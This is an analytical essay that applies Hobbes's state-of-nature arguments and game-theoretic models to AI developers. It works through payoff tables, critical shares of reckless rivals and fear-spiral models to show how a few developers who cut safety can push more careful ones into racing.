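# How a few reckless AI developers can undermine restraint among the rest

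## Moderate and dominating players, and what makes an AI developer reckless

Preemption means attacking for fear that the other side will attack first. It can start fights between people who would all have preferred peace. One of the oldest explanations, from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), rests on the idea that many people would keep the peace if others did, while some would rather prevail. Since the late 1960s, philosophers have restated Hobbes's argument in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In several of their models, a few people who would rather prevail drive the rest into war.

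Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar worry. Companies and states compete to build more capable systems, and a developer that saves time by skipping careful work may overtake those that don't. If a few developers are willing to do this, the rest may feel they have to do the same.

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes imagines people living without any government. They are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others. Nobody can feel safe, so the reasonable course is to overpower others before they try the same. Hobbes adds, with the word "also", that some people enjoy "acts of conquest, which they pursue farther than their security requires". Others would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they would not last long if they only defended themselves, so they have to attack too. Scholars dispute whether,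 in Hobbes's account, people would end up at war without these conquerors.

Hobbes lists glory as a cause of quarrel, alongside competition for gain and distrust, but pride alone does not make someone a conqueror. Piirimäe (2006), in *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan*, points out that for Hobbes everyone seeks glory defensively, because a reputation for hitting back deters attackers. Only a minority, the "reckless glory-seekers", enjoy glory so much that they risk their lives for it. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, distinguishes more sharply between resenting contempt, which is a reaction, and wanting to stand above others, which is a drive of its own. A laboratory whose staff hate to hear it called second-rate may still be content to go slowly if everyone else does.

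### One payoff table and three games

Game theorists call a player's private preferences and beliefs its type, which other players can only guess at. They follow the philosopher Gregory Kavka in calling Hobbes's modest people moderates and the conquerors dominators. The two types differ in how they rank four outcomes. In the table, higher numbers are better for the player, and the letters are the usual ones in the field.

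| What happens | Letter | Moderate | Dominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | R | 4 | 4 |
| The player strikes a rival that holds back | T | 3 | 5 |
| Both strike | P | 1 | 1 |
| The player holds back and the rival strikes | S | 0 | 0 |

A moderate likes mutual restraint best but would rather strike first than let a rival do so. A dominator ranks T above R. The 5 is a convenient choice, and any other value that keeps T above R would also make the player a dominator. Which game two players are in depends only on the order of their payoffs, but the sizes of the payoffs matter when a player has to weigh probabilities.

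When two moderates meet, each does best by matching the other. If a moderate expects the other to hold back, it gets 4 by holding back and 3 by striking. If it expects a strike, it gets 0 by holding back and 1 by striking. There are therefore two stable results, peace with 4 each and war with 1 each. This is an assurance game, because each moderate would hold back if it were sure the other would too.

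Two dominators face the better-known prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 5 instead of 4 by striking a peaceful rival, and 1 instead of 0 by striking a hostile one, so both strike whatever they expect the other to do. Each ends up with 1, although each would have received 4 if neither had struck.

When a moderate meets a dominator, the dominator strikes for the same reasons as before. The moderate knows this and strikes too, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. Philosophers call this mixed case the assurance dilemma. Both players strike, as in the prisoner's dilemma, even though peace was the moderate's first choice.

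Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, argues that the assurance game fits Hobbes's account better than the assurance dilemma does. Hobbes has one law of nature that requires people to lay down their arms if others will, and a separate one that requires them to keep their agreements. Moehler takes the first law to describe the problem people face before there is a state, which is a problem of assurance. Moehler also objects that the assurance dilemma covers only meetings between a moderate and a dominator. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, reply that the assurance game has the same fault, since it covers only meetings between moderates. Eggers seems right that if both types exist, moderates will meet moderates, dominators will meet dominators, and each will meet the other, so no single game can represent the whole state of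 nature.

This matters beyond the reading of Hobbes, because a model with only one kind of player can't be used to study how a few dominators affect the rest. If all the players are dominators, each would strike even a rival it knew to be peaceful, and removing one player changes nothing. If they are all moderates, there is no aggressor to fear, and players can only fear that others are afraid.

Having both moderates and dominators is still not enough to make conflict universal. Suppose ten players meet in pairs, one of them is a dominator, and everybody knows which. The dominator is in only nine of the 45 possible pairs. The other 36 consist of moderates who know they are both moderates, so they can keep the peace. If the types are hidden, every moderate has to decide how to treat a stranger who may be the dominator, which puts all 36 peaceful pairs at risk. Chung (2015), in *Hobbes's State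 of Nature*, takes this uncertainty to be Hobbes's main cause of conflict, and shows that war can become universal even when most people would strictly prefer peace.

Eggers has a shorter argument for why moderates go to war. A frightened player may use the maximin rule, which means choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. In the table, the worst result of holding back is 0 and the worst result of striking is 1, so a moderate who follows the rule strikes. The problem is that this moderate strikes whether dominators are half of the population or one in a million. A moderate who weighs the odds instead will have some critical share, the largest proportion of dominators at which holding back is still the better choice.

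### From striking to cutting safety

In AI development, a strike usually means that a developer shortens the testing of its own system, or releases one that nobody yet understands, and so gains time on a more careful rival. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that a company certain to be first would spend as much on safety as law, liability and customers made worthwhile, but that competition can push its spending below that amount. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise treats racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people in every area) as a willingness to give up some safety for an advantage. Sabotaging a competitor's computers or bombing its data centres would be a strike in Hobbes's own sense, but this would be unusual.

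R is now the payoff when both developers keep to a careful pace, and P is the payoff when both cut safety and race. A developer gets T for cutting safety and pulling ahead of a careful rival, and S for being careful and losing.

On this reading, much of the disagreement over which game describes the AI race is about whether the players are moderate or dominating. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the common view that everyone would like to stop but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. That view puts T above R. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. They argue that states that care above all about survival should not want to win a race that makes great-power war and loss of control more likely. That puts R above T. Abraham, Kavner and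 Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include both rankings in one model. But the ranking may also differ from one state or company to another, as Hobbes argued it does among people.

AI developers rank outcomes in the same way as Hobbes's players, and they also have to guess whether others are moderate or dominating. When the developers are states, the setting is the same too, because no power stands above them. Hobbes compared sovereigns to gladiators, with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another, and with spies in each other's countries. Companies differ because a government can make rules for all the companies in its territory, if it chooses to.

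The comparison with Hobbes is also imperfect because a Hobbesian attack is meant to hurt its victim, whereas a developer that cuts safety endangers itself, its rivals and people who have no part in the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this shared danger in a model of two states that each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that hits both states and can do more harm than winning is worth.

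That can reverse the order of the two lowest outcomes in the table. If two careless racers are much more likely to cause a disaster than one, a careful developer may prefer losing the race to joining it, which puts S above P. Gabriella Slomp and Manfredi La Manna proposed this ranking for Hobbes's state of nature, and it makes the game one of chicken. Eggers and Piirimäe both reject it, Eggers mainly because a person who waits to be attacked may be killed. That objection is weaker for AI companies, since a company that comes second normally survives, but it remains strong for a state whose leaders expect second place to mean subjection. Under some conditions in their model, Roussel and colleagues find that the leading state pauses for fear of catastrophe while the weaker one keeps racing. The moderate's original numbers rule out this outcome.

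Hobbes's assumption of equality, that the weakest can threaten the strongest, does not carry over well to AI developers either. Roussel and colleagues find the mutual race mainly where the two states are nearly level, so a reckless developer far behind the leaders should frighten them less than one close behind. Hobbes's preemptive attack also removes the danger, because a subdued enemy cannot strike back, but a developer that cuts safety leaves its rival able to see what happened and speed up in turn. This makes the case for going first weaker than in the state of nature.

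### Four sources of recklessness

A reckless developer cuts safety for speed whatever its rivals do. A moderate developer that races only because it expects the others to race can look exactly the same for years, and observers can tell the two apart only if the others verifiably stop. Developers that would keep racing anyway have different reasons for doing so, and different things might change their minds.

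An invented example, with numbers chosen to match the table, helps distinguish the reasons. A developer can either share the field with a careful rival, which is worth a certain 4, or cut safety and try to take the whole field. The attempt has a one in four chance of ending in ruin, worth −6, and otherwise leads to sole leadership, worth 6. Its average value is 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 6 = 3, the moderate's T. This is less than 4, so the developer holds back.

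Suppose instead that the developer puts the chance of ruin at one in ten. The attempt then looks worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 6 = 4.8, and it goes ahead. This developer differs from the moderate in its estimate of the risk, not in its taste for danger or victory, and one of them is wrong. Hobbes thought that nearly everyone overrates their own wisdom, which would make such a disagreement harder to settle. Evidence is the natural remedy. If shared tests or accident reports bring the estimate back to one in four, the attempt is worth 3 again. The same evidence would not change the decision of a developer that is reckless for some other reason, since it already accepted the estimate of one in four.

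Developers who are optimistic about the risk are also hard to bargain with, as payoffs from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrate. In that game, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe get 68 each, or nothing if the accumulated risk wipes them out, so mutual safety has the higher expected payoff when the chance of being wiped out is above 9/68, about 13 percent. A player who puts that chance at 25 percent expects 51 points from a mutual race and would welcome a binding agreement to be safe. One who puts it at 5 percent expects 64.6 and would refuse to sign. Unlike the dominator in the table, who prefers mutual restraint to mutual conflict, a sufficiently optimistic developer prefers the mutual race.

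A larger prize has the same effect on behaviour. If the risk stays at one in four but sole leadership is worth 8, the attempt is worth 4.5. The incentive depends on the gap between first place and a shared or second place, so fear of losing can motivate the attempt as much as greed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Such officials may already accept every warning about the technology and hate the gamble they are taking, so better tests won't change their decision, though a smaller gap might. If an agreement to share the benefits raises the value of mutual restraint from 4 to 5 for each side, restraint becomes worth more than the attempt. Roussel and colleagues find something similar in their model, where reducing the winner's advantage lowers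 how severe a catastrophe would have to be for a mutual pause to be stable.

A developer may also be reckless because it likes risk. Economists model this as satisfaction that rises faster than the payoff. Suppose ruin is worth 0, sharing 10 and sole leadership 12, and satisfaction is the square of the payoff. Sharing then gives 100, while an attempt at sole leadership with a three-quarters chance of success gives an average of three quarters of 144, or 108. The risk-lover therefore makes the attempt, even though it sees the same danger and the same prize as a moderate developer. Threatening it with damages after a disaster achieves little, because it would have nothing left to pay them with. A penalty for cutting corners works better. If winning this way reduces the payoff by 1, the average satisfaction from the attempt falls to three quarters of 121, or about 91, which is less than sharing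 gives.

The last motive is the love of being first, which is the closest to that of Hobbes's conquerors. Piirimäe borrows a formula from the political theorist Michael Taylor in which a player gives some weight to its own payoff and the rest to its lead over the rival. This simplifies to the player's own payoff minus the second weight times the rival's payoff. If the lead has a weight of one half in the shared table, striking a restrained rival is still worth 3, because the rival gets nothing. Mutual restraint falls from 4 to 2, because half of the rival's 4 is subtracted. The moderate player now prefers striking to mutual restraint, which makes it a dominator, even though its own payoffs haven't changed.

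The switch happens once the weight passes (R − T)/(R − S), which is 1/4 in this table. Piirimäe's own two sets of numbers give 1/3 and 1/7. Piirimäe admits that these values are guesswork, but the formula shows that a little vanity is enough to cause the switch when peace is only slightly better than a successful attack and far better than being attacked.

Sharing the benefits worked on the developer with the larger prize, but it fails here. If the payoff from mutual restraint rises to 5 for both sides, a player who gives the lead a weight of one half values that outcome at only 2.5, which is still less than 3. The shared payoff would have to exceed 6. It might take less to offer such a developer something else to be first in.

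Players who attack for gain and players who attack for glory can behave the same way, but Schaefer and Sohn offer a way to tell them apart. In their game, two players who hold back get $2 each, while a player who strikes a restrained partner gets $3 and leaves the partner nothing. A player who mildly dislikes inequality, and so subtracts a fifth of any gap between the two payoffs, values the strike at 2.4. A player who enjoys being ahead, and so adds the whole gap, values it at 6. Both value striking a restrained partner (T) above mutual restraint (R), and both are unconditional defectors, players who never hold back, but Schaefer and Sohn call only the second a dominator. The difference would show if striking earned the attacker only $2 and still left the partner nothing. The first player would then value the strike at 1.6 and leave the partner alone, while the second would value it at 4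 and strike.

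## How likely a reckless rival must be before a moderate strikes first

A moderate that can't see its rival's type has to act on how likely each type is. Game theorists call this situation a Bayesian game. Each player knows its own type and how common each type is, but not which type it is facing. A strategy gives an action for every type the player might be. The strategies form an equilibrium if no type could do better by changing its action while everyone else's stayed the same.

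In the simplest version, two players each decide once, at the same time, whether to strike. Each player is either a moderate or a dominator, with the payoffs in the shared table. Let q be the probability that the rival is a dominator. Dominators always strike, so only moderates have a decision to make.

### Deriving the critical share

Suppose that all the other moderates hold back, so that an attack can come only from a dominator. The moderate's two options then have these average values:

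- Holding back: (1 − q) × R + q × S
- Striking: (1 − q) × T + q × P

Holding back is at least as good when (1 − q)(R − T) ≥ q(P − S). R − T is the cost of a needless strike, which the moderate pays if the rival was peaceful. P − S is the cost of misplaced trust, which it pays if the rival was a dominator. Solving for q gives the critical share:

q* = (R − T) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

In the shared table, a moderate loses 1 point by striking another moderate and 1 point by holding back against a dominator, so the critical share of dominators is 50 percent. If 20 percent of rivals are dominators, holding back is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and striking is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, so the moderate holds back. If 60 percent are dominators, holding back is worth 1.6 and striking is worth 1.8, so the moderate strikes.

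In the table, being caught off guard scores 0, only one point worse than open conflict. A player who might lose everything would rate that outcome much lower. If S is −8, misplaced trust loses 9 points and the critical share falls to 1/10. If S is −98, it loses 99 points and the critical share is 1/100. This last moderate likes peace as much as the first one did and still prefers it to a successful attack by one point, but it has more to lose by being caught off guard, so a smaller share of reckless rivals is enough to make it strike.

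A weak preference for peace has the same effect. If S is set back to 0 and T is raised to 3.9, a successful attack is almost as good as mutual restraint, and the critical share is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent. This is a problem for the trust-dilemma view of the race to superintelligence, which according to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) holds even if the preference for mutual restraint is only mild. A mild preference is enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium between two states that know each other to be moderate, but its strength matters a great deal if each suspects that the other might be a dominator.

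*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* applies the same comparison of averages to AI companies, and derives five things that make a company more willing to develop responsibly. These are greater trust, meaning a higher probability that the other company will cooperate, and four changes in the payoffs, namely a higher R, a higher S, a lower T and a lower P. The formula also shows that when misplaced trust is very harmful, making mutual restraint slightly more attractive helps more than slightly reducing that harm. Starting from S = −8, where the critical share is 10 percent, raising R or lowering T by one point lifts the share to 2/11, about 18 percent. Raising S or lowering P by one point lifts it only to 1/9, about 11 percent. To reach 18 percent through S alone, S would have to rise from −8 to −3.5.

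In these calculations, q is the moderate's own estimate of how likely a rival is to be a dominator. In Hobbes's setting, that estimate might come from experience of people in general, but an AI company has to judge each of its particular rivals, and it may judge wrongly. If two moderates both have a critical share of 10 percent, and each thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the other is a dominator, both strike even though neither is one.

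### Chung's two routes to universal war

Chung uses a Bayesian game of this kind to reconstruct Hobbes's argument. Players are either modest or "vainglorious", Chung's word for dominators, and modest players fear for their lives if they trust the wrong person. Chung looks for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player forms beliefs by the rules of probability and acts as well as it can given those beliefs.

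According to Schaefer and Sohn, the central step in Chung's argument is a lemma that a preemptive attack is the dominant strategy for everybody, whatever their type. Chung proves that this holds if a substantial share of people are vainglorious or if people place an arbitrarily high value on their own lives. In either case, universal war is the only equilibrium.

The first route raises q above the critical share, q*. Holding back is then a mistake even if every other moderate holds back, and the case for holding back is weaker if some are expected to strike. Every moderate therefore strikes whatever it believes about the other moderates, and no peaceful equilibrium remains.

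The second route keeps q fixed and lowers S until q* falls below q. Suppose that 5 percent of people are dominators. With the payoffs in the shared table, the limit is 50 percent, so peace is possible. If S falls below −18, the loss from misplaced trust is more than 19 times the loss from a needless strike. The limit is then under 5 percent, and peace is impossible.

Chung's result that war can engulf a mostly peace-loving population would not hold with the table's original payoffs, because moderates would give up on peace only if dominators outnumbered them. The result requires that misplaced trust be worse for moderates than a needless strike. This seems a safe assumption for people who might be killed in their sleep, and it explains why Chung treats the value of life as central to Hobbes's pessimism.

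Schaefer and Sohn object to both routes. They think the first gives dominators too large a role, because Hobbes derives war from competition and distrust before he mentions people who enjoy conquest. They make two arguments against the second. First, Hobbes calls self-preservation the greatest good, but he also writes that pain can become so bad that people count death among the goods, so the people he describes must put a finite value on life. Second, an arbitrarily high value brings back the egoism that Chung wanted to keep out of Hobbes, because a person who valued life that much would refuse any act of kindness that carried the slightest risk.

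This second argument is right about the extreme case, but Chung's reasoning doesn't always require it. For any share of dominators above zero, some finite value of life is enough to make a moderate strike first. If the share is a little over 1 percent, S = −98 is enough. A moderate with that payoff who is living in peace would lose 102 points by being caught off guard, so a one in a thousand risk of that lowers their expected payoff by about a tenth of a point. They would happily take that risk for a friend. The moderate's concern need not be selfish either, since a parent or a government may dread a surprise attack mainly because of what it would do to others.

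If only one in a million people is a dominator, however, a moderate has reason to strike first only if misplaced trust is about a million times as bad as a needless strike. A one in a thousand risk of misplaced trust is then about as bad as a thousand needless strikes, and Schaefer and Sohn's description of someone who never takes a risk for anyone begins to fit. So they have a good objection to the claim that war follows however rare dominators are. But they grant that a small minority is enough in Chung's model, because its people value life so highly. This weaker claim is the relevant one for AI developers, since a company with a handful of rivals has little reason to put the chance that one of them is reckless as low as one in a million.

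The second route has a further condition, which makes a large difference for AI. Valuing life more highly must make misplaced trust worse without also making a needless strike worse. That is plausible if striking first is safe. Suppose instead that a player has a 20 percent chance of dying if it holds back and its rival strikes, 10 percent if both sides strike, and 2 percent if it attacks a peaceful rival, who may fight back. The more the player values its life, the more it minds that 2 percent as well. Its critical share starts at 50 percent and falls as the value of life rises, but never goes below 2/(2 + 10), about 17 percent.

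Valuing survival more makes Hobbes's moderate quicker to attack, but it can make a moderate AI developer more willing to hold back, because cutting safety endangers everyone. Suppose one careless developer creates a 10 percent chance of disaster and two create a 15 percent chance. If a disaster means a loss of 10 points, subtracting the expected loss from the payoffs in the shared table makes a needless strike 2 points worse than restraint, and misplaced trust only half a point worse than striking. The critical share then rises from 50 to 80 percent. If a disaster means a loss of 20 points, it reaches 100 percent. A very low critical share in AI would therefore have to come from fear of what the winner would do, or of coming second, rather than from fear of the technology itself.

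### Several rivals

A developer usually has more than one competitor, and a single reckless one may be enough to ruin the reward for restraint. Suppose that a moderate has n rivals and that each is reckless with probability q. If their types are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the others, the chance that all n are moderate is (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one is reckless is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, and the moderate can hold back only while this stays at or below q*. Each rival may therefore be reckless with probability of at most

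1 − (1 − q*)^(1/n)

With five rivals and a limit of 10 percent, the highest tolerable probability that a given rival is reckless is 1 − 0.9^(1/5), or about 2.1 percent. The table gives this probability for the three values of S used above.

| Number of rivals | S = 0 | S = −8 | S = −98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 29.3% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 12.9% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

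A moderate may therefore strike first even if it trusts each of its rivals. If it thinks each of five rivals has a 10 percent chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. This is about four times the risk it would accept if its limit were 10 percent.

Independence is a doubtful assumption for AI companies, which share investors, hire one another's staff and read the same research. If whatever makes one of them reckless tends to make the others reckless too, the chance of meeting at least one reckless rival is smaller than the formula gives. If either all five rivals are reckless or none is, the limit for each rises to 10 percent. If at most one of the five can be reckless, perhaps because there is room for only one company that sells itself on speed, the five probabilities add up and the limit for each is 2 percent. The 2.1 percent limit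 from the independent case is therefore close to the strictest possible, and if the assumption is wrong, that limit is more likely to be too strict than too lenient.

The assumption that one attacker is enough, and that a second makes things no worse, has a larger effect. It seems right if being overtaken by anyone is fatal to a company, or if the first to build some system takes the whole prize, but wrong if a lone reckless developer gains only a few customers. If it took two reckless rivals out of five to do the damage, and each was reckless independently of the others, the moderate could hold back until each rival's chance of being reckless reached about 11 percent. That is more than five times the earlier limit, and slightly more than it could accept from a single rival able to do the damage alone. The amount one reckless company can gain therefore matters as much as the number of reckless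 companies.

### Why a low share does not guarantee restraint

This assumes that the other moderates hold back. If a moderate expects them to strike, it strikes too, as in the assurance game, so mutual conflict is an equilibrium whenever P is higher than S. Only below the critical share is there also a second equilibrium, in which moderates hold back, and the payoffs alone don't determine which of the two the players will reach.

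The formula shows how much confidence moderates need in one another. Let m be the probability that a rival holds back if it is a moderate. The rival then holds back with probability (1 − q) × m, which must be at least 1 − q* for a moderate to hold back too. With a limit of 50 percent and 20 percent dominators, m has to be at least 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent, which leaves plenty of room for doubt. With a limit of 10 percent and 5 percent dominators, m has to be at least 0.9/0.95, or nearly 95 percent. In this second case, dominators already account for half of the 10 percent risk a moderate can accept, so doubts about fellow moderates can add at most another 5 percentage points.

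With several rivals, there is even less room for doubt about other moderates. If there are five rivals, the limit is 10 percent, and each rival has a 1 percent chance of being reckless, each moderate must be about 99 percent sure that any other moderate will hold back, even though 1 percent is well under the 2.1 percent in the table.

Schaefer and Sohn point to two ways of choosing which equilibrium to expect. Mutual restraint is payoff-dominant, meaning it is better for everyone. Conflict is usually risk-dominant, which in a two-player game like this one means that striking is the better choice against a rival who is equally likely to strike or hold back. In the shared table, with moderates only, striking and holding back tie at 2 points each. Adding any dominators makes the rival more likely than not to strike, which favours conflict. With S = −8, striking is clearly better, at 2 points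 compared with −2 for holding back.

Schaefer and Sohn also mention experiments in which players who could talk to each other almost always reached the better equilibrium. But promises are less credible when a rival might secretly be a dominator. Players in an assurance game have no reason to lie about wanting peace, while a dominator does, because it gains most when its rival believes it.

Models of AI development have the same two equilibria. Roussel and colleagues model two states. In the region of their model they call the Trust world, a catastrophe would be costly enough for each state to pause if the other pauses, but not if the other races. In the region they call Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both to race. The boundary between the two regions depends on the cost of catastrophe, one state's lead over the other and the prize. Because each state knows the other's type, this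 boundary is different from the critical share, but the Trust world poses the same problem of trust.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and keeping pace with safety research is not. If the danger is high, the reverse is true, and at intermediate levels both are equilibria. Faster safety research favours restraint, but it does not eliminate the racing equilibrium even when it advances almost as fast as the firms can. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, because it can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Neither firm is reckless by nature, so the racing equilibrium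 doesn't depend on either being a dominator.

A second model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), adds the reckless rival. Two firms advance until they decide to stop for good, and each suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. In the case used to study trust, a rational firm would always like to stop if its rival did. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. If trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. These two ranges of trust match the zones on either side of the critical share.

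When trust is high, there is a third zone that the simple game lacks. In this zone, the chance that two rational firms race forever is very small in every equilibrium, and it shrinks with the square of the odds that a rival is crazy. The zone exists because the firms can respond to each other. In the simple game, both firms choose at the same moment, so a moderate that holds back cannot influence its rival. Here, a rival will eventually see that a firm has stopped, and a rational rival then has a reason to stop too.

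Being able to see the rival stop doesn't always help, though. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first destroy the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once. It shortens the wait for proof that the other firm has stopped, so each would rather stop second. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

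## How fear spreads from reckless players to cautious ones

If all moderates have the same payoffs, they have the same critical share, and they can all hold back as long as the share of dominators is below it. But some moderates are more easily frightened than others. Suppose 2 percent of players are dominators, and a few moderates strike as soon as the risk of attack reaches 2 percent. Players who foresee this now expect a risk of perhaps 4 percent. That is too much for some other moderates, who strike as well and raise the risk again. This chain, called unravelling, can continue until everybody strikes.

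In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) compare this spread of fear to a bank run. Depositors who don't need their money may still withdraw it because they expect others to, and a small chance that somebody needs cash can be enough to start the run. They credit Thomas Schelling with the first clear statement of the argument, in 1960. The argument is now called the Hobbesian trap, and its mechanism is called a fear spiral.

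### Players who differ in the cost of attacking

Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, give a simple version with two players, who each decide once, at the same time, whether to strike. Three quantities determine the payoffs:

- c is what a player pays whenever it strikes.
- μ (the Greek letter mu) is what it gains by striking a rival that holds back.
- d is what it loses by holding back when the rival strikes.

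| | Rival strikes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player strikes | −c | μ − c |
| Player holds back | −d | 0 |

The loss d is larger than the gain μ, because conflict destroys value. Both players have the same μ and d, but each has its own c, which the other can't see.

A player whose c is below μ is a dominator, since it gains by striking a peaceful rival. A player whose c is between μ and d is a moderate. Baliga and Sjöström call a player whose c is above d a dove, and it holds back even when certain that the rival will strike. In the letters used for Hobbes's players, a dove ranks S above P. A careful AI developer might do the same if joining a race made a shared disaster much more likely.

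For an AI developer, c would include the accidents, lawsuits and resignations it expects from cutting safety. The gain μ is the value of a lead over a careful rival, and d is the harm from being overtaken while careful. A developer that is optimistic about accidents has a low c, and enough optimism makes it a dominator, however little it cares about winning.

Let p be the probability that the rival strikes. Holding back then costs pd on average, while striking brings in (1 − p)μ − c. The player does better by striking if

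c < μ + p(d − μ)

The right-hand side is the best-reply line. Only dominators have costs below it when p is 0, and everyone except the doves does when p is 1. The line also gives each moderate's critical share, (c − μ)/(d − μ). With μ = 0.1 and d = 1, a moderate with a cost of 0.19 tolerates up to a 10 percent chance of attack, and one with a cost of 0.55 tolerates up to 50 percent.

The line slopes upwards, so aggression by one player makes aggression more attractive to the other. Economists call such actions strategic complements, and the fear spiral depends on them. Baliga and Sjöström note that uncertainty can promote peace when aggression by one player instead deters aggression by the other (strategic substitutes).

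### The multiplier

If μ is still 0.1, d is still 1, and all costs between 0 and 1.5 are equally common, then dominators, whose costs are below 0.1, make up 0.1/1.5, or 6.7 percent, of players. A 6.7 percent chance of attack raises the best-reply line from 0.1 to 0.16. Moderates with costs between 0.1 and 0.16 then attack too, bringing the total to 10.7 percent. This raises the line to 0.196 and the total to 13.1 percent. Each round adds 60 percent as many attackers as the previous round did, and the total settles at 16.7 percent.

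Baliga and Sjöström find the end of the chain directly. Call the highest possible cost c̄, and let x be the cost at which a player is indifferent between striking and holding back. Everyone with a lower cost strikes, so the probability of attack is x/c̄. Putting that into the best-reply line gives x = μ + (x/c̄)(d − μ), and therefore

x = μc̄ / (c̄ − (d − μ))

Dividing x by c̄ gives the share of players who strike. Dividing that by the share of dominators, μ/c̄, gives a multiplier, the number of attackers for every dominator:

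c̄ / (c̄ − (d − μ))

| Highest cost c̄ | Dominators | Doves | Players who strike | Attackers per dominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 2.5 |
| 1.1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50% | 5.5 |
| 0.95 | 10.5% | none | 100% | 9.5 |

The formula applies only when there are doves, so the last row doesn't come from it. Once c̄ falls below d, no doves remain to stop the chain, and everybody strikes.

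In every row of the table, the share of players who strike equals the number of dominators divided by the number of dominators and doves together. This holds whenever all costs are equally common, so the moderates split in the same proportion as the dominators and doves. With 1 percent dominators, half of all players strike if 1 percent are doves, but only a tenth do if 9 percent are doves. In this model, then, a small reckless minority has a large effect only if the players who would never retaliate are also few.

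Fear can also grow without more dominators. If d rises from 1 to 1.2 in the first row, dominators are still 6.7 percent of players, but the share who strike rises from 16.7 to 25 percent because the higher loss turns some doves into moderates. Anything that makes second place look worse, such as a belief that the winner of the AI race will rule the rest, would have the same effect.

More rivals make the spiral much worse. Suppose a careful player faces five rivals, loses d if any of them strikes, and gains μ by striking only if all five hold back. With the costs in the first row, there is a 29 percent chance that at least one of the five is a dominator. The share of players who strike climbs from 6.7 percent to 24, 52 and 65 percent, then settles at about 66 percent, which is practically everyone except the doves. With one rival, the share was 16.7 percent. As with the critical share, this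 assumes that one attacker can do all the damage.

In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) trace the fear to the advantage of striking first. Two evenly matched players can share a prize equally or fight for all of it, and a player who attacks a peaceful rival is more likely to win. In an invented example, attacking first raises the chance of victory from 50 to 80 percent, and war costs each side 29 percent of the prize. Each player also has a private cost of attacking, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 29.5 percent of the prize. Before that private cost, a surprise attack is worth 80 − 29 = 51 percent of the prize, compared with 50 percent for peace. Only the 3.4 percent of players with a private cost below 1 percent of the prize are therefore dominators, who would attack even a peaceful rival. Everybody still attacks, although war leaves each side with an expected 21 percent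 of the prize at most.

If the first attacker's chance of winning were 78 percent instead, a surprise attack would be worth 49, and nobody would attack a peaceful rival. The chain of fear would never start, and peace would be the only equilibrium. Because a change of two percentage points moves the model from certain war to certain peace, using it to forecast what any real pair of rivals will do would be unwise. But it shows why a small change in the value of a head start can matter more than a large change in how peaceful most players are.

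### The Trust-unravelling Model

Schaefer and Sohn's Trust-unravelling Model uses the game described earlier. Each player gets $2 if both show restraint and $1 if both strike. If only one strikes, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Players differ in how much they mind inequality, and each values an outcome at its own payoff minus α (alpha) times the gap between the two payoffs. Schaefer and Sohn call α the modesty parameter. A player with an α of zero cares only about its own money, while a player with a negative α enjoys being ahead but still dislikes being behind.

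Now let p be the share of other players who hold back. A player with a positive α values the two options at:

- Holding back: 2p − 3α(1 − p)
- Striking: 3(1 − α)p + (1 − p)

Holding back is at least as good when

p ≥ 1/2 + 1/(6α)

Players hold back only if they expect more than half of the others to do so. A player with α = 1 needs to expect 66.7 percent of the others to hold back, and a player with α = 0.5 needs to expect 83.3 percent. The requirement reaches 100 percent at α = 1/3, so any player with a lower α is an unconditional defector. The rest are conditional cooperators, who will hold back if they expect enough others to.

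Schaefer and Sohn consider a population in which every α from 0.2 to 1 is equally common. One player in six has an α below 1/3 and will strike whatever happens, so at most 83 percent can hold back. Players with an α below 0.5 hold back only if more than 83 percent of players do, so they strike too, which leaves 62.5 percent. Even the most modest player holds back only if 66.7 percent do, so nobody holds back.

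They also prove a stronger result. Everyone can hold back if the lowest α is exactly 1/3 and the highest is 1, but if the lowest is below 1/3 by any amount, universal conflict is the only equilibrium. On the face of it, one unconditional defector in a million would destroy trust completely.

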